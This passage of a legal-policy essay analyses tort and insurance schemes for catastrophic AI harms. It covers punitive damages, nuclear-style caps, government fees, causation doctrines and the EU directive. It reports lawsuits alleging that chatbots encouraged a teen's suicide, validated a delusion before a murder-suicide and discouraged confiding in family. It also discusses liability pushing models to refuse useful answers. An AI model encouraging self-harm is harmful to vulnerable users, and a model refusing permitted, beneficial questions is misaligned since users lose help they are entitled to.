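A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement for AI and raise or remove its own cap. Weil thinks a statute would also help with the constitutional problem, because the Court worries about fair notice and developers would know in advance that they would pay for uninsurable risk. Weil adds that some precedents support high multiples, and that these awards would serve the usual purpose of punitive damages, deterrence. A statute would also have support from *Gore*, in which the Court told judges to respect legislators' views about suitable penalties.

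This answers the objection about notice better than the objection about size. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a grossly excessive award as arbitrary in itself. A developer also learns little about its likely penalty from a statute that leaves the amount to a jury, which might choose $80 million or $80 trillion. A fixed schedule of charges would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. No ordinary state or federal statute could overrule *Williams*, which interprets the Constitution.

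Politics may be as large an obstacle as the courts. Weil told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state lawmakers he had spoken to were afraid of the technology lobby. But he thought making companies pay for the risk might look moderate if politicians became worried enough to consider banning or pausing AI development.

Weil also proposes, in the abstract of the article, that the legislature send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Some states already take a share for other purposes. Oregon takes 70%, mostly to compensate crime victims, and Indiana takes 75%. Under Indiana's split, a $450 million award would put $337.5 million in the fund and leave the plaintiffs $112.5 million, which is still a strong incentive to sue. The developer would pay the same amount, so the split need not weaken deterrence.

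It could weaken deterrence through settlements, however. If the plaintiffs and the developer both expected a $450 million award, both would gain by settling for $200 million before trial. The fund would get nothing unless the statute also gave it a share of settlements. Taking a share could create a new constitutional problem. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit when the government receives none of the money. A developer could argue that the ban does apply when a state fund collects most of the award.

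### Capped liability on the nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would not use punitive damages. Trout objects that Weil's awards would be unprecedented, would change all of tort law and might be unconstitutional. A statute limited to AI would avoid changing the rest of tort law. Trout also thinks that small harms closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts would improvise their estimates of the relationship, with widely varying results. Developers would then have such unreliable guidance about what to fix that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards. This last objection seems the most serious, because the awards can prevent catastrophes only by changing what developers do beforehand.

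Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents at nuclear power plants. The act originally required $60 million of private insurance and added $500 million from the government. Today the operator of a large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must each contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. After a serious enough accident, the operator gives up most of its defenses, including the defense that it was careful.

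Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of a biological or chemical weapon, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so a hospital that used the model could not be sued. The law would cap the developer's liability and require private insurance up to the cap.

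Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, even without a cap. If a cap is well above a developer's assets and insurance covers the difference, the developer faces more of the risk than it would without either. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears the risk above the cap. He thinks such a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Weil also thinks less AI development is the right outcome when the risk outweighs the benefits, so he would not accept Trout's point about the $200 billion as a reason for a cap.

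It is also unclear who would sell the insurance if Weil is right that policies cover only up to about $10 billion. The nuclear industry gets most of its $16 billion in accident coverage from the owners of more than 90 reactors rather than from insurers. Half a dozen AI developers would each have to promise more than $2.5 billion to match that total, and more than $30 billion to reach $200 billion.

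Trout expects insurers to prevent accidents as well as pay for them. Insurers have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums, so they would have to inspect developers and study how a disaster might happen. Nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear power industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives were fired as a result.

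That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Federal regulators were also supervising the plants closely, so the insurers may not deserve much of the credit. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to only about $70 million in payments, so no American accident has required payments from the larger layer of coverage.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Trout now recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and leads to one specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting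 Company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from a bigger insurance market.

### A government insurer for the largest risks

For risks that no private insurer could cover, such as human extinction, Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If the fee matched the expected harm, developers would pay for the risk whether or not a near miss happened.

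Under this approach, Ramakrishnan's developer would bear society's whole expected cost. That cost is $4 billion without safety measures and $400 million with the comprehensive regime, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. Hiding small accidents, the quick fix that made the punitive damages ineffective, would not help the developer here because it does not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

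But this works only if the fee falls when the developer becomes more careful. Trout criticizes the fees for government nuclear coverage because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave the operator no reason to run the plant more safely. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount of computing power could then pay the same fee, however different their safeguards. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which seem necessary for the proposal to work.

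A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

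score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30% of the experts say that the chance of a disaster is above one in 10,000, but on average the group predicted that only 15% would say so. Each expert in that 30% scores log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. Each of the others scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19, because the group expected 85% to give their answer. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, provided that most other people are honest.

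A payment large enough to matter to an expert might not influence a developer facing a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. That removes the reason to understate the risk, but a developer could then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. To limit this, Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But the method compares the experts only with one another, and honest experts can all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

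Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, as Weil would with the safety fund, but has a more detailed plan for choosing projects. Developers would contribute to the ones they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Trout notes that a developer could cheat by posing as several contributors.

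### Insurance that grows with a model's capabilities

Weil's own insurance requirement, described in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, would increase coverage with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. A regulator would decide how much harm the model could do, and the developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price it could afford. Alternatively, the developer's investors could put up enough money to cover the loss themselves. The requirement would need a statute because courts cannot create it. Weil was still presenting it together with strict liability and punitive damages in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

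One purpose of insurance is to restrain developers who do not believe in the risk. In 2024, Weil gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger of extinction. Punitive damages might not worry such a company, because it would not expect to pay them. An insurer would be more cautious because its own money is at stake.

Under this plan, the regulator sets the amount of coverage and the insurer sets the price, so officials don't have to estimate the probability of a disaster, which is the hardest calculation. But insurance can cover only harm that somebody could pay for. For the rest, Weil would use punitive damages, which face all the constitutional limits above, and Trout would use the government's fee.

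### Whether officials or juries would set a better price

Officials setting Trout's fee and jurors setting Weil's award would both have to estimate the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. Jurors would also have to estimate how likely the near miss had been and how much the precautions against it would have reduced the larger risk, and they could get either estimate wrong. Officials can also compare many models and change the fee every year, while a jury decides only once.

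Weil's point that juries know how the system failed is a good argument against a fee that never changes. But officials could also learn from near misses. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, they could have raised the fee for similar models without waiting for a lawsuit. Weil also doubts whether regulators understand AI well enough to write safety rules, but those doubts matter less here because officials would need to estimate the danger, not know how to remove it.

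Mistakes in the fee would still matter. If officials underestimated the risk from the developer in Ramakrishnan's example by a factor of ten, the developer would choose the advanced safety regime instead of the comprehensive one. A tenfold overestimate would not change its choice of the comprehensive regime, but it would raise the developer's total cost from $400 million to $2.2 billion, and the developer might give up on a worthwhile model. A punitive award set ten times too high would hurt only a developer that had, or expected, a near miss.

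Companies that pay the fee may also lobby officials for years, which would be harder to do with a jury that sits for one case. Trout's survey would help if the government followed it. On balance, a fee looks easier to get roughly right than punitive damages, especially for disasters that experts can break down into steps, such as an attack on a power grid. For extinction, both methods are guesswork, but the government can at least correct a fee based on a bad guess. A fee also doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model caused a particular injury, as a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must.

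## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

Under strict liability, the victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model caused their injuries. The developer could defeat their claim by winning any one of four disputes: whether an AI system played any part, which company's system it was, whether the harm would have happened without it, and whether a criminal who used it broke the chain of causation.

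Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to start an epidemic. For several months he questions two companies' AI models and reads whatever public sources he can find. He then releases a pathogen that kills 300 people, a loss of $3 billion at $10 million per life. Company A runs its model on its own servers and keeps records of conversations. Company B published its model's weights, and he ran a copy on his own computer, which he later destroyed. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the two companies. Assume the court has already accepted that releasing such models is abnormally dangerous, so the families don't have to prove fault.

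### Whether a model played a part, and whose

Investigators can't tell from a pathogen whether the person who made it learned from a chatbot or a textbook, and they could take months to decide that the outbreak was deliberate. By then Company A might have deleted its records or be unable to match them to a man who had used a false name. Even OpenAI was slow to link the Hugging Face breach to its own models.

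Company B would be harder to connect to the attack. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so Company B has no record of what anyone asked the model. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their weights, because the victims of a cyberattack, for example, would struggle to show which model the attacker had used. Under negligence, a court might hold a developer careless for choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason, but Ramakrishnan sees nothing in strict liability that would offset that incentive.

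A riskier release causes more harm that the developer might have to pay for, but strict liability can still favor it if the harm is harder to trace. Suppose that hosting a model creates a 1% chance of a $3 billion attack, which victims could trace to the model 80% of the time. Publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack, but victims could trace only 20% of the attacks. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $24 million if it hosted the model and $12 million if it published the weights. Under negligence, if hosting counted as reasonable care and publishing did not, it would expect to pay nothing for hosting and $12 million for publishing. Strict liability would therefore favor publishing, the more dangerous choice, unless victims could trace at least 40% of the attacks that used the published model.

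Several companies may also have contributed to a single system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the court let claims proceed against Google as well as Character Technologies, which made the chatbot app. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model and supplied computing services the app needed to run.

### Whether the attack would have succeeded anyway

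Even if the police recover enough evidence to show that the man used both models, the families still have to prove, for each company, that its model was more likely than not a but-for cause of the attack. Both companies will argue that he could have carried it out using only public sources.

Imagine 40 successful attacks like this one, by people with the same abilities and the same access to information:

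| What the attacker needed | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Public sources alone would have been enough | 10 |
| Company A's model | 10 |
| Company B's model | 16 |
| One of the two models, but either would have done | 4 |

Company A's model was necessary in only 10 of the 40 attacks, so there is a 25% chance that it was a but-for cause of this one. The chance for Company B's model is 40%. Both companies would therefore win, even though there is a 75% chance that the attack would have failed if neither model had been available.

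Courts developed a partial answer to this in cases about fires. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, each person who set one can say that the house would have burned anyway, but courts usually treat both fires as causes. Counting the last four attacks this way would raise the chance to 35% for Company A and 50% for Company B. Company B's 50% is just short of "more likely than not".

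Nobody would have figures this neat. The best evidence would probably come from experiments comparing novices with and without access to a model, and the developer may be the only one who has the results.

Strict liability makes causation somewhat easier to prove. Under negligence, the families would have to show that the attack would have failed if Company A had taken the precaution it left out, which is harder than showing that it would have failed without Company A's model. If the precaution would have stopped only 4 of the 10 attacks that needed the model, there is a 10% chance that it would have stopped this attack, compared with a 25% chance that the attack needed the model.

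Weil uses this problem as an argument for strict liability. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a developer that skips some safety tests and releases a model that gives someone physically harmful advice. The injured person has to show that the tests would have led the developer to hold the model back or add safeguards, which may be hard when nobody can trace why the model gave the advice.

### A criminal in between

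Company A could concede that its model was necessary and still argue that the man's crime, not the model, was the proximate cause of the deaths. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the defendant could not have foreseen what the other person would do. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let school districts proceed with most of their case against Meta and other social media companies. It excluded some allegations because the unforeseeable conduct of third parties had broken the chain of causation.

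Developers would have trouble calling bioterrorism unforeseeable, since they test their own models for the ability to assist it. The Second Restatement also provides that someone else's crime does not protect a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites this rule alongside a case about the anthrax letters of 2001. Robert Stevens died after inhaling anthrax, and his widow claimed that it came from a government laboratory with poor security. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse.

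The anthrax decision is most useful against a developer whose model weights have been stolen. Company A willingly gave the man access to its model, which makes the cases that protect gun makers relevant again. It would be odd, though, if a company that was robbed of something dangerous owed victims more than one that supplied it to anyone who signed up.

Both of those authorities concern negligence. For abnormally dangerous activities, the Second Restatement imposes strict liability even if another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly causes the harm, but it does not mention deliberate crimes. The Alaska Supreme Court extended strict liability to a case involving one in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves had blown up a store of explosives to hide their theft, and the court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable for damage to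 nearby buildings. It reasoned that thieves destroy evidence often enough that the explosion was not very surprising. The families could make the same argument about terrorists and AI models, but courts in other states do not have to follow the Alaska decision.

OpenAI is already using the defense that someone else committed the crime. A woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. Company A would find it harder to say that it could not have known after months of recorded conversations about pathogens. Company B could truthfully say that it knew nothing, but only because it chose a kind of release that it could not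 monitor.

The defense is weaker if the model helped to create the criminal's motive, unlike in the pathogen example, where the man had his motive before he asked either model anything. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a claim that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his is suing in federal court. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records a judge's April 2026 ruling that his estate's case could proceed alongside hers. A jury that believed the claim about ChatGPT would find it hard to regard the killing as independent of the chatbot.

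### Relaxing the proof of causation

Some scholars think AI systems are too opaque for ordinary tort trials. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin made the best-known version of this argument about self-driving cars, predicting costly disputes over obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is probably exaggerated. In ordinary car cases, courts look at evidence such as the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and its accident record. They can do the same for AI without explaining how the algorithm works, just as they decide whether a driver was careless without explaining how the driver's brain works.

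Ramakrishnan takes the difficulty of linking the injury to the developer's carelessness more seriously, but replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would have prevented a whole class of deserving plaintiffs from recovering damages. If a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. The most important example in practice is asbestos litigation. Many workers with cancer could not have proved under the ordinary rules that a particular manufacturer's asbestos was responsible, so courts changed the rules, sometimes without fully acknowledging it.

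In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her family had no direct proof that the extra dose, rather than the drug at a normal dose, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. If Company A had left out a standard safeguard against helping with biological weapons, this rule would probably allow the families' case to reach a jury.

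Judges are most lenient about proof of causation when the defendant behaved badly. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a ship's captain who chose not to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but in 1962 a federal appeals court ordered full damages. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of one can more easily make up for weak evidence of the other.

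Ramakrishnan concludes that even under strict liability, a company's carelessness would probably still influence judges and juries in close cases, though they would not say so. They might also become stricter about causation, which would hurt the victims of careless companies, but Ramakrishnan calls this speculative.

The families could avoid much of that danger by offering evidence of carelessness, even though strict liability did not require it. The argument is more troubling for Weil's preferred example, a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Its victims would have no carelessness to show, so they could expect less help with causation in the situation where strict liability is supposed to make a difference.

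### Making the companies disprove it

A court can go further and make the defendant prove that it did not cause the harm. The classic case is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. The companion could not tell whose gun had fired it. California's highest court held both hunters liable unless either could prove the shot was not his.

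Burden shifting would help the families if the man had used only one of the two models and nobody knew which. Company A could search its records and perhaps clear itself. Company B has no records, so it would probably have to pay. This would give developers a reason to keep track of what their models do and make publishing weights somewhat less attractive.

But burden shifting would achieve nothing if everyone accepted the figures in the table. Company A could show a 75% chance that its model made no difference, and Company B could show a 60% chance, so both would meet their burden. The rule helps when evidence is missing, but it does little when good evidence shows that each defendant's model probably made no difference.

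Shifting the burden could also be harsh, because it would sometimes make a company pay $3 billion for an attack that its model had nothing to do with. One of the two hunters had certainly fired the shot, whereas the attacker might have needed only public sources.

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. California's highest court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug the plaintiff's mother took.

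Suppose nobody knows which model the man used. Company A's model accounts for 60% of all use of sufficiently capable models, and Company B's accounts for 15%. Under *Sindell*, Company A would pay $1.8 billion and Company B $450 million. The families would have to seek the remaining $750 million from other developers or go without it.

Market-share liability worked for DES because the companies all made the same drug, so a company with 10% of sales had probably caused about 10% of the cancers. AI models differ in what information they can provide and which questions they refuse. The most popular model might have excellent safeguards and contribute to very few attacks, but its developer would still pay the largest share. A court could base the shares on risk instead, using tests of how much each model helps novices, though experts would probably disagree about the results.

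*Sindell* also solves only the problem of identifying the company. The daughters could show that DES causes cancer, but the families here would still have to show that the harm would not have happened without some model's help. If public sources would have been enough, there is no basis for dividing the damages among developers.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

Under proportional liability, a company pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it caused the harm. Using the table's figures, Company A would pay 25% of $3 billion, or $750 million, and Company B would pay 40%, or $1.2 billion. Those payments leave out another $300 million for the four attacks for which either model would have been enough. The court could split that amount between the companies.

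Proportional liability best matches the economic argument for strict liability. Company A would pay each family's damages multiplied by the probability that releasing its model was necessary for the attack. The release was necessary for 10 of the 40 attacks, and those 10 did $30 billion of harm in total. If Company A pays a quarter of the damages in all 40, it pays $30 billion. Under the ordinary rule it pays nothing, because no family can show a probability above 50%. If the probability were 60%, the release would have been necessary for 24 attacks, but the ordinary rule would make Company A pay for all 40.

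American courts have mostly confined this approach to medical malpractice. In 1983 Washington's highest court let the family of a cancer patient sue after a late diagnosis allegedly reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so the claim would have failed under the ordinary rule. Courts that accept such claims usually award damages for the lost chance of survival, not full damages for the death.

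Doctors have survival statistics for many kinds of cancer, but there are no comparable statistics on bioterrorists who consult chatbots, so a jury could find expert support for a probability of 5% or 50%. Proportional liability also has no natural lower limit. A search engine might have raised the man's chance of success by 1%, and 1% of $3 billion is $30 million. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous activities would exclude most such defendants.

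### Collecting from whoever can pay

If a court found that both companies had caused the attack, joint and several liability would let the families collect the full $3 billion from either one. Company A could then ask Company B to contribute. If Company B were a start-up with $100 million, Company A, not the families, would bear the shortfall.

Many states have abolished or restricted joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays only its own share. The jury may then assign a share to the criminal as well. If it assigned him 80% of the responsibility, the two companies would together owe $600 million, and the families would have no realistic way to collect the other $2.4 billion.

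The Future of Life Institute would make all the frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly and severally liable for a catastrophe, and divide the cost among them according to how much each contributed. That covers a company that builds on another company's model, but Companies A and B developed their models separately, so on this wording it is unclear whether either would have to pay for the other. Joint and several liability also would not help families who cannot prove that anyone in particular caused the harm.

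### Keeping records

American plaintiffs can already demand documents from a company they have sued, but Company A can't hand over conversations that it deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. A statute could require developers to keep records of dangerous requests for several years and show them to people with a plausible claim. If a company failed to keep these records, the court could presume that the missing records would have supported the victims.

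Good records would show what the man asked, what the model told him, and whether he had already learned it elsewhere. Record-keeping is therefore the most useful single remedy against Company A, though it may also clear the company if the records show that its model refused to help. The drawback is that developers would have to store some very private conversations, many of them with students, novelists and worried parents.

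A duty to keep records cannot work for Company B, because its model ran on the man's own computer. The families would have to rely on whatever the police recovered, or on tests of what the model could have told him. If a legislature imposed the duty only on hosted models, it would give developers even more reason to publish weights to avoid liability. The legislature would need to combine the duty with some form of burden shifting for published models.

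### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The parties in the first major suits agree on which chatbot the victim used but dispute what it did to him. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project described her son's suicide as the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct after months of manipulation by the app's characters. The defendants argued that the failure-to-warn claim should be dismissed because Garcia had not said that she restricted her son's use of technology or routinely read warnings. She had alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known about the dangers. The court accepted this and found no authority requiring her to describe a history of heeding warnings.

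The defendants also argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. The court held that by releasing the app they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. These were rulings on whether the claims could proceed, so the judge had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

No jury will test these claims, because the parties settled in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Legal Newsline reports that the parties released few details.

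*Raine v. OpenAI* could produce a ruling on causation. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

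OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

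Those facts are relevant but not decisive. A person can be at risk for years and still die only because something made the risk worse. Ramakrishnan gives the similar example of a child with an existing mental illness, where the evidence on causation could be too unclear to reach a jury unless the judge relaxed the usual rules. Both sides in *Raine* are relying on the same chat records, which give the jury far more evidence than the families in the pathogen case would have against Company B.

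*Raine* is still pending. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it among the coordinated suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* says the court found that the suits raise common questions of law and fact. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his son Mathias. He also makes a claim about what a warning would have changed, saying the boy would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

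### Presumptions and disclosure in Europe

The European Union has written several of these remedies into law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026. A correction published in May 2026 made it apply to products placed on the market after December 8, a day earlier than in the original text. Older products remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

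A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. But a claimant who presents a plausible case can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

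The court presumes causation when the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect, causation or both, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

If the man had released his pathogen in Europe, the families could use the disclosure rule to get Company A's records once they had enough evidence to make their claim plausible. A court might well decide that a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Deaths from an epidemic are typical of that defect, so the court would then presume causation. Company A could try to rebut the presumption by showing a 75% chance that the man would have succeeded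 without its model, as it could under American burden shifting.

Company B might argue that it is exempt, because the European Union's rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives its weights away to attract business would probably not qualify, since free supply can still be commercial. But even if the exemption did not apply, the families could not demand records that Company B never had, and a presumption of causation does not establish which company's model the man used.

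The directive is clearer about third parties. A company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The man's crime would therefore not reduce the award against a company whose defective model helped cause the deaths.

These rules are still less strict than Weil wants. A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defense. A developer might use this defense if a frontier model caused harm through an unforeseen ability. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses from the epidemic.

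The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and has since withdrawn it. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a developer's fault had led to the system's output. This would have made it easier to connect a skipped safety test to a model's dangerous advice, a problem Weil describes. But claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so the families would have had to show that the attack would not have caused an epidemic without Company A's answers.

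## Whether liability would discourage useful AI and safety testing

If the law made causation easier to prove, developers would pay damages more often, so they might withhold things people need. In the first example, strict liability kept a model off the market even though it would have done more good than harm, because the developer would have paid for all the harm but collected nothing for the benefits to other people. Ramakrishnan considers this mismatch a powerful objection to strict liability for any useful activity. He thinks the objection is even stronger for general-purpose models, which, like computers and the internet, help many people who never pay the companies that make them.

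### Decisions about single answers

A developer decides whether to release a model and, through training examples and written principles, how readily the model answers different kinds of questions. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine.

Suppose each answer is worth $2 on average to the person who asks and earns the developer 10 cents. Suppose also that one answer in 20 million contributes to a fatal overdose, so at $10 million per life the expected harm is 50 cents per answer. Society gains $1.50 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 40 cents, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing as long as giving the answer was reasonable, so it would let the model answer.

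Chatbot companies charge by the month or by the amount of text, not by what a particular answer is worth, and many users pay nothing. This makes it hard for the developer to charge 50 cents more for the answer, even though most people who needed it would pay.

Ramakrishnan finds the same problem in medical diagnosis. If a doctor's chatbot suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis and the patient dies, a strictly liable developer pays for the death. If the chatbot catches an illness the doctor missed, the developer gets only its usual fee. The problem also arises when a user asks for code that could be used in an attack. The user is probably innocent, but the developer gains little by helping and might have to compensate a stranger harmed by the code.

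Strict liability could also lead companies to prefer business customers over the public. Some members of the public who use a chatbot will have mental health problems, so Ramakrishnan expects consumer products to create more liability than equally profitable services for businesses. A negligence rule reduces this distortion but does not remove it.

Anthropic already seems to worry that liability could make AI answers less useful. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and contrasts useful information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

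The objection is much weaker when a developer can make an answer safer without making it less useful. Suppose that checking for signs of distress before answering costs 2 cents and cuts the expected harm from 50 cents to 5. A strictly liable developer would add the check, keep answering and make 3 cents. Weil expects liability mostly to have this effect if developers have good ways to reduce risk. Strict liability suppresses a useful answer only if the remaining expected harm plus the cost of precautions exceeds what the developer earns from the answer.

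### Paying for the benefits directly

Weil and Shavell both reply that if AI brings benefits its developers cannot charge for, the government should subsidize the developers. Shavell argues that strict liability combined with subsidies is the right policy in principle, because the developer would then bear all the costs of its activity and receive all the benefits. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He describes excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause as a poorly targeted subsidy. Excusing them is also worth the most to the developers that do the most damage.

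An older argument for liability does not rely on the subsidy. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine on a public road set fire to a haystack. An English judge said that a machine that did not earn enough to pay for its damage was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That is true only if the owner's earnings reflect the machine's full value to other people.

Ramakrishnan responds to the subsidy proposal by arguing that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to refuse a particular request. If the government gave the developer in the medicine example $100 million, the developer would still lose 40 cents on each answer about doses, so it would take the money and train the model to refuse. To remove that incentive, the government would have to pay at least 40 cents for each such answer without also paying for answers that do more harm than good, so officials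 would need to know the value of an enormous variety of answers. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme and is not sure that one should.

Courts need similar information to decide whether an answer was negligent, but they need it only about the answers that led to lawsuits.

The government could instead wait for an injury and reimburse the developer if the answer had been worth giving. Ramakrishnan thinks this might be more workable, but points out that the government would then pay for injuries caused by AI. It would be wasteful to make victims win a lawsuit against the developer first.

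Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about liability for single answers. A company can be led by a grant to build a model that diagnoses rare diseases, but it will still make the model too cautious if it has to pay for every mistake. A negligence standard only partly solves this problem, because juries make mistakes and even a successful defense costs money. Ramakrishnan would therefore have judges dismiss many weak claims early. Courts have done this in other fields, for instance by ruling that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses.

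### If strict liability covered only catastrophes

Most of Ramakrishnan's examples would fall outside a rule that covered only catastrophes. An overdose or a missed diagnosis kills one person, so negligence would still govern the claim. He acknowledges that a rule limited to abnormally dangerous activities would suppress fewer benefits than general strict liability.

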